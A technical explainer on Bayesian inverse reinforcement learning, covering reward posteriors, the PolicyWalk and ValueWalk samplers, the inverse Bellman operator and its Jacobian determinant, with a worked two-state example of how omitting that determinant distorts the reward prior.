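# Sampling reward posteriors through value functions and the inverse Bellman operator

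## Reward posteriors, the cost of planning and the inverse Bellman operator

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out an agent's goals from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which scores states or actions, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In IRL, an observer has a record of the agent's choices and a model of the environment, and looks for a reward function that would explain the choices. The problem goes back at least to Rudolf Kalman's work on control theory in 1964, and Stuart Russell introduced it to machine learning in 1998.

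Most IRL methods return a single reward function, whereas Bayesian IRL returns a probability distribution over reward functions, called the reward posterior. In *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chan and van der Schaar (2021) studied doctors' decisions to put intensive-care patients on a ventilator, a setting where nobody can let a half-trained policy experiment on patients. The spread of the posterior shows for which kinds of patient the records are too thin to support a firm view of the doctors' aims.

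Computing time has been the obstacle to sampling reward posteriors, because a sampler must check thousands of candidate rewards against the behaviour, and each check usually means solving a planning problem. A group of newer methods proposes a value function first and calculates the reward from it, using an equation called the inverse Bellman operator.

### The reward posterior

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities p(s′|s,a) for landing in state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes a reward one step later worth γ times as much. The optimal Q-function, Q*(s,a), is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. The state value V(s) is the largest Q-value available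 in s. The Bellman equation ties these together:

Q*(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) V(s′), with V(s′) = max_b Q*(s′,b)

Forward planning means starting from R and solving this equation for Q*.

To treat actions as evidence, one also needs a model of how a demonstrator with a given reward behaves. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the probability of an action grow exponentially with its Q-value. In its now standard form this Boltzmann likelihood is

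P(a|s,R) = exp(αQ*(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(αQ*(s,b))

The rationality coefficient α (some papers write β) sets how strongly the demonstrator prefers better actions. If two actions have Q-values 9 and 10, the demonstrator picks the better one 73% of the time at α = 1 and 95% of the time at α = 3. At α = 0, both actions are equally likely. Multiplying these probabilities over all the recorded state-action pairs D gives the likelihood p(D|R), and Bayes' rule gives the posterior, p(R|D) ∝ p(D|R) p(R), where p(R) is the prior. The transition probabilities also affect how likely a trajectory is, but they cancel because they do not depend on the reward.

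Ramachandran and Amir instead wrote the likelihood as the exponential of α times the summed Q-values, divided by a constant. But the denominator above changes with R. Dropping it when comparing two rewards would favour whichever one gives higher Q-values overall, which is presumably why later papers write it out in full.

Outside knowledge enters through the prior. "Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" suggests a uniform prior over a bounded range when nothing is known about the rewards, a Gaussian or Laplace prior centred on zero when most states have almost no reward, and a Beta prior for planning problems, where most states have low rewards and a few goals have high ones. The paper also tests an Ising prior, which correlates the rewards of neighbouring states, on simulated dungeon games, and it recovered rewards closer to the true ones than uninformed priors did. Because the prior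 affects the inferred rewards, it matters a good deal whether a method that samples value functions still applies the prior the user specified.

### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

More data will not shrink the posterior to a point, because different rewards can explain the same behaviour. A constant reward, for example, makes every action optimal, so it is compatible with anything a perfectly rational agent does. The Boltzmann model rules out constant rewards, since a demonstrator with one would act at random, but many other ambiguities remain. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. On a 3×3 board, an expert heads for a corner square where the episode ends. The corner may have a positive reward, or every square may have a negative reward, only mildly so in the corner, and the expert may be trying to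 end the episode.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much freedom remains. Their demonstrator maximises reward plus an entropy bonus of weight λ, a bonus for keeping its choices varied, and the observer knows its choice probabilities π(a|s) perfectly. Pick any number v(s) you like for each state. Then exactly one reward function produces that behaviour and has v as its value function:

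R(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) v(s′)

With n states and k actions, a reward has nk entries. The choice probabilities in each state sum to one, so the behaviour supplies only n(k−1) independent numbers and leaves n degrees of freedom. On a 144-state board with four actions, even unlimited demonstrations would leave 144 of the 576 degrees of freedom undetermined. (The same gap appears in the Q-values, because adding a constant to all of them in one state doesn't change the Boltzmann probabilities.) Cao and colleagues show that observing the same demonstrator under a second discount factor, or in a sufficiently different environment, would determine the reward up to a constant. With a single environment, only the prior can choose among the rewards that fit the behaviour equally well. Real demonstrations are also finite, which adds ordinary sampling uncertainty.

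### PolicyWalk

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws samples from a distribution whose density we can calculate only up to an unknown constant. The reward posterior is such a distribution, since the missing constant in Bayes' rule is an integral over every possible reward. At each step, an MCMC sampler proposes a new point, then moves there or stays where it is with a probability that depends on the ratio of the densities at the two points. The unknown constant cancels in this ratio. With a suitable acceptance rule, the share of time the sampler spends in any region approaches that region's posterior probability.

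Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, walks over a grid of reward vectors with spacing δ. Their rewards depend on the state alone, so the grid has one dimension per state.

1. Start at a random grid point R. Find its optimal policy π with policy iteration, a planning algorithm that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it.
2. Propose R′, a neighbouring grid point picked at random.
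3. Compute the Q-values of the old policy π under R′.
4. Check whether any action now beats the one π prescribes. If none does, π is still optimal and its Q-values are Q* for R′. Otherwise run policy iteration again, starting from π, to get the new optimal policy and its Q-values.
5. Move to R′ with probability min{1, p(R′|D)/p(R|D)}, or else stay at R. Return to step 2.

The third and fourth steps save computation. For a fixed policy π, values are linear in the reward, with V = (I − γT)⁻¹R, where T is the policy's transition matrix. While π remains optimal, the sampler needs only this linear calculation. When π changes, the new policy is usually close enough to the old one that a few rounds of policy iteration suffice. At the end, the sampler averages the rewards it visited. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the optimal policy for the average reward has the lowest expected loss over the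 posterior, so a risk-neutral apprentice needs only that average.

They also proved that the chain converges in on the order of N² log(1/ε) steps for N states and error ε, given a uniform prior and rewards no larger than about 1/N. They considered the size limit harmless because the rewards can be rescaled afterwards. I don't think that works as stated, because shrinking the rewards also weakens the evidence unless α rises to compensate, and the bound grows exponentially in the product of α and the reward limit. The theorem also limits only the number of steps, not the computation each step requires.

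### What planning inside the loop costs

The sampler must compute Q* for each proposed reward before deciding whether to accept it, so rejected proposals take as much computation as accepted ones. This is tolerable on a small board, but in larger environments planning means training a neural network. Chan and van der Schaar point out that training a deep Q-network (DQN) easily takes hours and would have to be repeated thousands of times. At two hours a run, 5,000 proposals would take more than a year.

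Steps per second is a poor measure of a sampler's speed because successive draws are correlated. PolicyWalk moves one grid step at a time, so a thousand consecutive draws may carry no more information than a handful of independent ones. If ρ_k is the correlation between draws k steps apart, N draws are equivalent to roughly N / (1 + 2Σρ_k) independent draws, or effective samples. Seconds per effective sample therefore penalises a method both for steps that take long to compute and for steps that move only a short distance.

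Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) takes longer steps. It treats the current point as a ball on a landscape whose valleys are the regions of high probability, gives the ball a random push, and uses the gradient of the log density to follow its path. The point where the ball stops becomes the proposal. Proposals tend to be far away and still plausible, so the sampler accepts most of them. The No-U-Turn Sampler, a popular variant, stops the ball when its path starts to double back. Each proposal requires many evaluations of the density and its gradient, so if each evaluation includes planning, the sampler must plan many times per proposal.

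Bajgar and colleagues timed these samplers on gridworlds with 9, 36 and 144 states. PolicyWalk needed 0.86, 9.00 and 246.43 seconds per effective sample, so a thousand effective samples on the largest gridworld (12×12) would take almost three days. Replacing PolicyWalk's grid steps with HMC while keeping the planning cut these times to 0.80, 4.18 and 18.44 seconds. Their own sampler, ValueWalk, uses HMC without any planning and needed 0.77 seconds on the largest gridworld. The factor of 24 between the two HMC samplers there is the clearest indication of how much time planning takes, but the comparison is imperfect because ValueWalk also moves through a different space, where successive draws may be more strongly or more weakly correlated.

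### The inverse Bellman operator

Planning solves the Bellman equation for Q*. Solving it for R takes only a subtraction:

R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) max_b Q(s′,b)

This is the inverse Bellman operator in its hard form. The soft form replaces the maximum with a smooth version, the scaled log-sum-exp:

R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) (1/α) log Σ_b exp(αQ(s′,b))

The smooth value exceeds the maximum by at most log|A|/α, where |A| is the number of actions, so the two forms converge as α grows, but they describe different demonstrators. Under the hard form, the demonstrator's choices are noisy but its Q-values assume optimal actions from the next step onwards. Under the soft form, the demonstrator earns an entropy bonus for varying its actions, and its Q-values include that bonus. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) uses the soft form with α = 1. Substituting Q(s,a)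 = v(s) + λ log π(a|s) and λ = 1/α into the soft operator gives the formula of Cao and colleagues.

When γ is below 1, both forms are one-to-one, and every reward comes from exactly one Q-function. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) relies on the hard version of this fact. Suppose two Q-functions yield the same reward, and let d be the largest gap between them over all states and actions. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels the rewards, so the gap at any state-action pair equals γ times the average difference between the two Q-functions' maxima at the next state. Those maxima differ by at most d, so d ≤ γd, which forces d = 0.

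Every reward has a Q-function, which can be found by starting with any guess and repeatedly replacing Q with R + γE[max Q]. Each round multiplies the distance between any two guesses by at most γ, so the sequence converges to the same solution from any starting point. This is the Banach fixed-point theorem. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) applies it to the hard case, and Garg and colleagues prove the soft case in the same way. The argument fails at γ = 1, because adding a constant to every Q-value would then leave the reward unchanged.

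The proof also explains why planning takes more computation than applying the inverse operator. One application of the inverse operator visits each state-action pair once and averages over the possible next states. One round of the iteration above does the same arithmetic, but the planner has to repeat it until Q stops changing. At γ = 0.99, cutting the error by a factor of a thousand can take about 690 rounds. Policy iteration needs fewer rounds but solves a linear system in each. Planning is also more sensitive to changes in its input. Xu shows that a change of size ε in the reward can shift Q* by as much as ε/(1−γ), a hundredfold amplification at γ = 0.99, whereas a change of size ε in Q never shifts the reward by more than (1+γ)ε.

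This small example has two states, A and B, two actions, "stay" and "move", and γ = 0.9. "Stay" keeps the agent where it is. "Move" from B always reaches A, while "move" from A reaches B 80% of the time and fails otherwise. The Q-values are arbitrary.

| State and action | Q | Expected next V (hard) | Reward (hard) | Reward (soft, α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 9 | 10 | 0 | −0.28 |
| A, move | 10 | 11.6 | −0.44 | −0.51 |
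| B, stay | 12 | 12 | 1.2 | 1.18 |
| B, move | 8 | 10 | −1 | −1.28 |

The hard values are V(A) = 10 and V(B) = 12. Moving from A leads to an expected value of 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 10 = 11.6, so its reward is 10 − 0.9 × 11.6 = −0.44. The other three entries take a line each. Going back is slower: starting from zeros, the iteration needs 68 rounds to bring every Q-value within 0.01 of the table. A sampler that proposes the Q column, meanwhile, can read the Boltzmann likelihood straight off it, and has the reward it needs for the prior after four subtractions. (Strictly, the prior density also needs a determinant that accounts for the change of variables.)

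All this assumes that the Q-table and the reward have the same number of free entries. Suppose the user believes that rewards depend on the state alone, as Ramachandran and Amir did. The table above gives state A two different rewards, 0 and −0.44, depending on the action, so it falls outside the set of rewards the user allows, and almost any other Q-table would too. There are four numbers to propose and only two to infer. The remedy, as Bajgar and colleagues note in the ValueWalk paper, is to propose one value per state and use

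R(s) = V(s) − γ max_a Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

With V(A) = 10 and V(B) = 12, this gives R(A) = −0.44 and R(B) = 1.2. The Q-values for the likelihood follow from Q(s,a) = R(s) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) V(s′), so staying in A now has a Q-value of 8.56 instead of 9. This last step requires the transition probabilities, because V alone doesn't determine Q. Garg and colleagues face this problem when they learn state-only rewards. Rewards that depend on the state, the action and the next state need a table of values indexed by all three.

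### AVRIL

AVRIL (Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning) also avoids the planning loop, but it gives up MCMC sampling. Chan and van der Schaar used variational inference, which picks a convenient family of distributions and adjusts its parameters until the member is as close as possible to the posterior. Their family is Gaussian, with a neural network supplying a mean and a variance for the reward at each state. Fitting it still requires the Q-values of each candidate reward, so AVRIL trains a second network to represent a single Q-function. This network learns to predict the demonstrator's actions, with a penalty whenever its implied reward, Q(s,a) − γQ(s′,a′) over consecutive recorded steps, is improbable under the reward distribution. Both networks train together in a single run that takes minutes. But one Q-function cannot match a whole distribution of rewards, and Chan and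 van der Schaar call the joint fit "theoretically suspect" before adopting it as an approximation. The resulting error is visible on the 3×3 board, where Bajgar and colleagues compared AVRIL with samples from the true posterior. For some states, AVRIL's reward distributions were far too narrow and assigned extremely low probability to the true rewards of both the goal and the obstacle.

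## ValueWalk in finite environments

Bajgar and colleagues introduced ValueWalk in the same 2024 paper and used its samples to show that AVRIL's reward distributions were too narrow. ValueWalk is an MCMC sampler for the same posterior as PolicyWalk, but its chain moves through Q-functions. The inverse Bellman operator converts each Q-function the chain visits into a reward sample.

### Algorithm 1

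The paper's Algorithm 1, the core of the method, takes a candidate Q-function as a vector with one entry per state-action pair and returns a number proportional to its posterior density. HMC repeats this calculation at every point along its simulated trajectory.

1. Find the greedy policy π, which takes the action with the highest Q-value in each state.
2. Build the matrix P̄, with a row and a column for every state-action pair. Its entry P̄(s,a;s′,a′) = p(s′|s,a) π(a′|s′) is the probability that an agent taking action a in state s lands in s′ and then takes a′.
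3. Compute the reward vector R = (I − γP̄)Q, where I is the identity matrix. This is the hard inverse Bellman operator in matrix form.
4. Evaluate the reward prior at R and multiply it by det(I − γP̄). The result is the prior density of Q.
5. Multiply by the Boltzmann likelihood of the demonstrations, which needs only the Q-values.

At the end of the path, HMC accepts or rejects Q and R together.

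The two-state example from the previous section shows what the matrices look like. The Q-values were 9 and 10 for staying and moving in A, and 12 and 8 for staying and moving in B, with γ = 0.9. The greedy policy moves from A and stays in B. The matrix I − γP̄ is then:

| | A, stay | A, move | B, stay | B, move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 1 | −0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| A, move | 0 | 0.82 | −0.72 | 0 |
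| B, stay | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B, move | 0 | −0.9 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying the second row by the Q-values gives 0.82 × 10 − 0.72 × 12 = −0.44, the same reward for moving from A as before. The determinant is 0.82 × 0.1 = 0.082.

Suppose each reward has a standard normal prior, and the record contains one move from A and one stay in B, with α = 1. Leaving out constants, the prior density of the rewards (0, −0.44, 1.2, −1) is 0.268. The likelihood is 0.731 × 0.982 = 0.718. Algorithm 1 multiplies these by the Jacobian determinant, 0.082, and returns about 0.016. The sampler uses only the ratio of this value to the value returned for another Q-function.

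### Where the determinant comes from

The user specifies a prior over rewards, but the chain samples Q-functions, so the prior must be converted into a density over Q-functions that assigns the same probability to corresponding regions. If the inverse Bellman operator maps a tiny box of volume v around Q to a region of volume Jv around R, then p_Q(Q) × v = p_R(R) × Jv, so p_Q(Q) = J p_R(R). Here J is the absolute value of the determinant of the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives ∂R(s,a)/∂Q(s′,a′).

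Those derivatives are easy to find. R(s,a) contains Q(s,a) itself, which contributes a 1 on the diagonal. It also contains −γ p(s′|s,a) max_b Q(s′,b) for every possible next state s′. Unless two actions tie, a small enough change in Q does not alter which action is best in s′. The maximum therefore has derivative 1 with respect to the greedy action's Q-value and 0 with respect to the others. Putting the two parts together gives

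∂R(s,a)/∂Q(s′,a′) = I(s,a;s′,a′) − γ p(s′|s,a) π(a′|s′)

which is an entry of I − γP̄. Q-functions with exact ties have zero total volume, so they don't affect the density.

The formula needs no absolute value because this determinant is always positive. Every row of P̄ is a probability distribution, so the eigenvalues λ of P̄ have magnitude at most 1. The determinant is the product of the factors 1 − γλ. Real eigenvalues give positive factors, and complex eigenvalues come in conjugate pairs whose factors multiply to a positive number.

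All Q-functions with the same greedy policy share the same P̄. For these Q-functions, the reward is a linear function of Q and det(I − γP̄) is constant, so, as Bajgar and colleagues point out, the sampler can store the determinant and recompute it only when the policy changes. By Sylvester's determinant identity, det(I − γP̄) equals det(I − γT), where T is the state-to-state transition matrix under the greedy policy. With 144 states and four actions, the sampler can therefore compute the determinant of a 144×144 matrix instead of a 576×576 one.

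When a path crosses from one greedy policy to another, the reward changes continuously but the determinant jumps. HMC uses gradients to guide its path, and the gradient does not reflect the jump. In practice, Bajgar and colleagues replace the greedy policy with a softmax policy, with its own sharpness ᾱ, because it is differentiable.

The softmax has side effects that they do not discuss. P̄ now changes with every change in Q, so a stored determinant is only approximately right. Nor is I − γP̄ exactly the matrix of derivatives any more, because the policy inside P̄ also depends on Q. The derivative of the softmax average Σ_b π(b|s′) Q(s′,b) with respect to one Q-value is

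π(b|s′) × [1 + ᾱ(Q(s′,b) − the average)]

and Algorithm 1 keeps only the π(b|s′). Take two actions whose Q-values differ by 2.4/ᾱ. The true derivatives are 1.10 and −0.10, whereas the softmax probabilities are 0.92 and 0.08. A large ᾱ confines the discrepancy to near-ties, so it probably does little harm. The scaled log-sum-exp would avoid it altogether, since its derivatives are exactly the Boltzmann probabilities. (That would mean assuming the soft demonstrator, of course.)

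Bajgar and colleagues also remark that, in practice, the samples "do not differ significantly" if they leave the determinant out, but they give no numbers and do not name the environments they checked. Leaving it out is equivalent to dividing the user's reward prior by det(I − γP̄), which can vary more than tenfold between policies even in the two-state example.

### What Theorem 1 proves

ValueWalk runs a valid MCMC chain over Q-values, but the goal is to sample rewards. Theorem 1 in the ValueWalk paper shows that the rewards computed from those Q-values are also valid samples from the reward posterior.

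The proof uses detailed balance, which guarantees that a chain leaves its target distribution unchanged. For any two points x and y, the probability density of jumping from x to y, divided by that of jumping from y to x, must equal the target density at y divided by the target density at x. For example, if the target density at y is three times that at x, the density of jumping from x to y must be three times the density of jumping back.

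Theorem 1 assumes that the Q-chain satisfies this condition for the posterior that Algorithm 1 computes. To translate a jump from Q to Q′ into a jump from R to R′, divide its density by det(I − γP̄′), where P̄′ belongs to Q′. The same division turns the posterior density of Q′ into the posterior density of R′. Write q for jump densities. The ratio for the reward chain is then

q_R(R′|R) / q_R(R|R′) = [p_Q(Q′|D) / det(I − γP̄′)] / [p_Q(Q|D) / det(I − γP̄)] = p_R(R′|D) / p_R(R|D)

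This is detailed balance for the reward posterior.

The translation works only if each reward corresponds to exactly one Q-function. For the greedy policy, the contraction argument in the previous section guarantees this whenever γ < 1. With the softmax average, that argument can fail. The absolute values of the derivatives 1.10 and −0.10 add up to 1.2, and 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 is more than 1, so at γ = 0.9 the gap between two Q-functions need not shrink. The proof then no longer rules out two Q-functions giving the same reward, though this doesn't show that it ever happens.

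Detailed balance does not guarantee that the chain reaches every part of the posterior. Bajgar and colleagues assume that it does (ergodicity), and under this assumption the samples converge to the posterior from any starting point. Their theorem gives no rate of convergence, unlike the bound that Ramachandran and Amir derived for PolicyWalk under a uniform prior. Without the determinant, the same reasoning would apply, but the chain would converge to the posterior for the altered prior.

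### Rewards that depend only on the state

If rewards depend on the state alone, ValueWalk samples a vector of state values V and computes R(s) with the state-only formula from the previous section. The greedy action in s is the one that leads to the highest expected V. The derivative of R with respect to V is the matrix I − γT, so the correction is the same state-sized determinant as in the Q-function version.

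The likelihood becomes simpler. The Q-value of an action is R(s) plus γ times the expected next value, and R(s) is the same for every action in s, so it cancels from the Boltzmann formula:

P(a|s) ∝ exp(αγ Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) V(s′))

The demonstrator's choice in a state depends only on where the actions lead, so the reward of the state itself has to be inferred from other evidence, such as whether the demonstrator goes out of its way to reach it. The formula also requires transition probabilities for the actions the demonstrator did not take, so this version depends more on a good model of the environment than the Q-function version does.

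Bajgar and colleagues used the state-value version in their gridworld experiments, so on their largest board ValueWalk sampled 144 numbers, as many as PolicyWalk did.

### Unknown transition probabilities

When nobody knows the transition probabilities, Bajgar and colleagues suggest either estimating them from the demonstrations or sampling them along with the Q-values.

The transition probabilities are estimated by counting. If the demonstrator took action a in state s ten times and landed in s′ seven times, the estimate of p(s′|s,a) is 0.7. Only state-action pairs that the demonstrator tried have counts, so the sampler can compute rewards and apply the prior only at those pairs. On the 3×3 board, the expert never steps on a dangerous square, so there are no counts for actions taken from it. AVRIL, which did not use the transition probabilities, inferred a reward for that square no lower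 than for most other squares. Bajgar and colleagues acknowledge that ValueWalk without a transition model would have the same problem.

The alternative is to let the chain propose a Q-function and a full set of transition probabilities P together. The user supplies a second prior, p_P, over transition probabilities, and the posterior becomes

p(Q,P|D) ∝ p_P(P) p_R(R) det(I − γP̄) Π P(s′|s,a) × exp(αQ(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(αQ(s,b))

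where the product runs over the recorded transitions. The factors P(s′|s,a) no longer cancel. The determinant keeps its form, because the change of variables converts Q into R and leaves P alone. The demonstrator's choices also carry some indirect information about the environment, since a candidate P scores badly if it turns the Q-values that explain those choices into rewards that the prior considers implausible.

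This version tracks uncertainty about both the rewards and the environment, but it adds many dimensions. A board with 144 states and four actions has 576 next-state distributions to infer. Bajgar and colleagues report no experiments with this version.

### The 3×3 gridworld

The test board has nine squares. The agent starts in the top left corner, and the episode ends in the top right corner, which gives a reward of 10. The square between them gives −30. Bajgar and colleagues generated 50 steps of demonstrations and placed an independent normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10 on the reward of each square. They drew 1,000 samples with ValueWalk after 100 warm-up steps, which HMC uses to tune its step size. They drew a million samples with the original PolicyWalk because its successive samples are much more strongly correlated.

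For ValueWalk, the convergence statistic R̂, which is close to 1 when chains have mixed well, was at most 1.01 for every reward. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, was used to compare ValueWalk's and PolicyWalk's results for each square. All nine p-values were above 0.2, so the test found no significant difference. If the test compared the 1,000 ValueWalk samples with PolicyWalk's full million, the largest gap on any square was at most about 3.4 percentage points.

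PolicyWalk samples rewards directly and needs no determinant, so the agreement is an end-to-end check on Algorithm 1, including the softmax shortcut, though a limited one. Bajgar and colleagues checked each reward separately and could have missed errors in how the rewards vary together. If leaving out the determinant makes no visible difference on this board, the test also could not have detected a missing determinant. They report the comparison only for the smallest board and used the larger ones to measure speed.

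A Gaussian approximation would not capture the shape of the posterior. Most rewards cluster around their true values, but the distribution for the dangerous square has a long tail on one side. The goal square's reward is negative only in samples where other squares also have negative rewards, a correlation that reflects the ambiguity about the goal square described in the previous section.

Some pairs of rewards are very tightly correlated. Nearly all the samples give the dangerous square a lower reward than the two squares below it, which accounts for the expert's detour. The detour is evidence about the relative rewards of the squares, and much weaker evidence about the absolute reward of any one of them. Plots of some pairs of rewards have a sharp edge, because the posterior gives almost no probability to ratios beyond a certain value. Summarizing the posterior by nine separate means and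 variances would lose the correlations, and with them most of what the demonstrations show about the detour.

### Speed

The previous section gave some of the times that Bajgar and colleagues measured on larger boards. The table below has the full set, in seconds per effective sample, and its last two columns split ValueWalk's advantage in two. Comparing PolicyWalk with PolicyWalk-HMC, the version that takes HMC steps but still plans, isolates the gain from HMC. Comparing PolicyWalk-HMC with ValueWalk gives the gain from moving to value space. (When PolicyWalk-HMC computes a gradient, it treats the optimal policy as fixed, which is correct almost everywhere because a tiny change in the reward rarely changes the policy.)

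| States | PolicyWalk | PolicyWalk-HMC | ValueWalk | Gain from HMC | Gain from value space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.1× | 4× |
| 36 | 9.00 | 4.18 | 0.71 | 2.2× | 5.9× |
| 144 | 246.43 | 18.44 | 0.77 | 13× | 24× |

HMC makes almost no difference on the smallest board, because the extra planning along each path cancels most of the gain from longer steps. It helps on larger boards, probably because PolicyWalk changes only one reward by one grid step per proposal, so with 144 rewards it needs at least 144 proposals to change each one once.

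Working in value space makes the sampler four times faster with nine states, and this advantage also grows with the size of the board. Together, the two changes make ValueWalk 320 times faster than PolicyWalk at 144 states. At that size, ValueWalk takes about 13 minutes to produce a thousand effective samples, while PolicyWalk-HMC takes about five hours.

The speedups of 13 and 24 are specific to the combinations tested. HMC is 13 times faster when every candidate needs planning. Nobody timed a sampler that takes grid steps in value space, so HMC's speedup without planning might be larger or smaller. Bajgar and colleagues also give a single time for each combination, with no spread across runs.

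Going from 36 to 144 states quadruples the number of unknowns but raises ValueWalk's time per effective sample by only 8%, probably because fixed software overhead, not arithmetic, accounts for most of the time on boards this small. Arithmetic will eventually dominate, because the time for a standard determinant calculation grows with the cube of the number of states. With ten times as many states, that calculation would take about a thousand times longer. These figures therefore give little indication of how long ValueWalk would take with thousands of states.

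ValueWalk's speed matters most when the sampler has to run repeatedly, as in active IRL, where the learner chooses which demonstration to request next and then updates its posterior. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restarted the sampling after every new demonstration, drawing between 200 and 1,000 samples each time. They used ValueWalk in the environments where every state had its own random reward, but PolicyWalk in an environment with a more structured reward.

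The likely reason is the mismatch in dimensions described in the previous section, which arises whenever a few parameters determine the rewards of all the states. PolicyWalk can sample those few parameters directly, but it has to plan for each candidate.

When each state has its own reward, ValueWalk has become a reference for evaluating faster approximations. Bajgar and colleagues used it this way in 2026 on 100 random 8×8 gridworlds, and ValueWalk's 90% credible intervals contained the true reward for 88.8% of the states.

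## A two-state example of how the reward prior can be distorted

The determinant takes a lot of computation on large boards, and Bajgar and colleagues remark that the samples barely change without it. How safe it is to leave out depends on how much it varies among the rewards the sampler visits. In a two-state world, we can calculate the effect exactly.

### The prior a sampler uses without the determinant

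Without demonstrations, a correct sampler should simply reproduce the reward prior. As the previous section noted, leaving out the determinant gives a different prior:

density over rewards ∝ p_R(R) / det(I − γT)

where T is the state-to-state transition matrix of the greedy policy. With demonstrations, the likelihood multiplies this density as usual.

If the agent stays in a state forever, the value of that state is R/(1 − γ), so at γ = 0.9 a range of rewards one unit wide corresponds to a range of values ten units wide. A chain that moves through values without a correction spends ten times as long in that range as it should under the reward prior. The determinant is needed because different policies stretch the space by different factors. If the factor were the same for every policy, it would cancel when the sampler compares two candidates.

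Rewards with the same optimal policy have the same determinant, so omitting it leaves their relative probabilities correct. Omitting it changes only the total probability of the rewards that share each optimal policy.

### Loops determine the determinant

When transitions are deterministic, an agent that follows a fixed policy must eventually return to a state it has already visited, unless the episode ends first. Every policy therefore consists of some loops and some paths leading into them. If the loops have lengths ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on, then

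det(I − γT) = (1 − γ^ℓ₁) × (1 − γ^ℓ₂) × …

The agent never returns to states on the paths, so with a suitable ordering of the states, their part of the matrix is triangular with ones on the diagonal and contributes a factor of 1 to the determinant. Within a loop of length ℓ, T moves each state to the next one. Its eigenvalues λ there are the ℓ complex numbers whose ℓ-th power is 1, and multiplying 1 − γλ over all of them gives 1 − γ^ℓ.

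At γ = 0.9, a loop of length one (staying put) contributes a factor of 0.1 to the determinant, a loop of length two contributes 0.19, and a loop of length ten contributes 0.65. A terminal state contributes a factor of 1 if the sampler assigns no future value after it, which Bajgar and colleagues ensure in their 2026 paper by setting γ to zero for terminal transitions. If every state leads to the end of the episode, the determinant is 1, and each loop makes it smaller. Omitting the determinant therefore inflates the probability of rewards that make the agent loop, most of all when there are many short loops.

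The determinant varies much more on larger boards. On a 12×12 board where the agent may stay in any square, it is 0.1 for a policy that heads for one square and stays there, 10⁻¹⁴⁴ for a policy that stays put everywhere, and almost 1 for a policy that tours all the squares in a single loop. A sensible prior gives very little probability to the last two policies, but the sampler multiplies even a tiny probability by a huge factor if the determinant is small enough.

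When transitions are random, a more general formula applies:

−log det(I − γT) = Σ_k (γ^k / k) × Σ_s T^k(s,s)

Here k = 1, 2, 3, …, and T^k(s,s) is the probability that an agent starting in s is back in s after k steps. The determinant is small when the agent is likely to return soon to the state it started in. In the example from the previous sections, moving from A failed 20% of the time. A failed move leaves the agent in A, which counts as a return after one step, so the determinant for "move from A, stay in B" was 0.082 instead of the 0.1 that a reliable move would give.

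### The calculation

"Move" now always succeeds, from either state, and γ is still 0.9. The four rewards, for staying and moving in A and in B, have independent standard normal priors. The figures below are calculated from the formulas, not taken from a published experiment.

Staying in both states is optimal if neither state offers a better deal through a single move. Staying in A forever is worth 10R(A,stay). Moving to B and staying there is worth R(A,move) + 9R(B,stay). The agent therefore stays in both states when

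10R(A,stay) − 9R(B,stay) − R(A,move) > 0

and the same inequality holds with A and B swapped. The left-hand sides are normal variables with mean zero, variance 100 + 81 + 1 = 182 and covariance −180, so their correlation ρ is −0.989. The probability that two such variables are both positive is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π), which comes to 2.4%. It is this low because the two rewards for staying must be nearly equal. If staying pays noticeably better in B, one move is enough to get there.

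Moving from both states makes the agent alternate between them. It is optimal when

R(A,move) + 0.9R(B,move) − 1.9R(A,stay) > 0

and, again, when the inequality holds with the states swapped. Each left-hand side has variance 5.42 and their covariance is 1.8, so the correlation is 0.332 and the probability is 30.4%. In the remaining 67.3% of cases, the agent stays in one state and moves from the other.

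Dividing each of these by its determinant gives 2.36, 6.73 and 1.60. Rescaling the quotients to add up to one gives the probabilities without the determinant.

| Optimal policy | Determinant | Intended probability | Probability without the determinant | Average reward for staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in both states | 0.01 | 2.4% | 22.1% | 0.63 |
| Stay in one, move from the other | 0.1 | 67.3% | 62.9% | 0.22 |
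| Move from both states | 0.19 | 30.4% | 15.0% | −0.54 |

The third column adds up to 100.1% because of rounding. The sampler makes staying in both states nine times more common than the user intended and halves the probability of moving from both.

For each policy, the last column gives the average of the two rewards for staying, taken over the reward functions for which that policy is optimal. Weighted by the intended probabilities, these averages sum to zero, because the user gave every reward a mean of zero. Weighted by the distorted probabilities, they come to about +0.20, and the rewards for moving average −0.20. The resulting prior favours staying by about 0.4 standard deviations, even though the user expressed no preference between staying and moving.

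A higher discount factor makes the exaggeration worse. At γ = 0.99, the intended probability of staying in both states is 0.23%, but without the determinant it is 21.1%, about 93 times as high.

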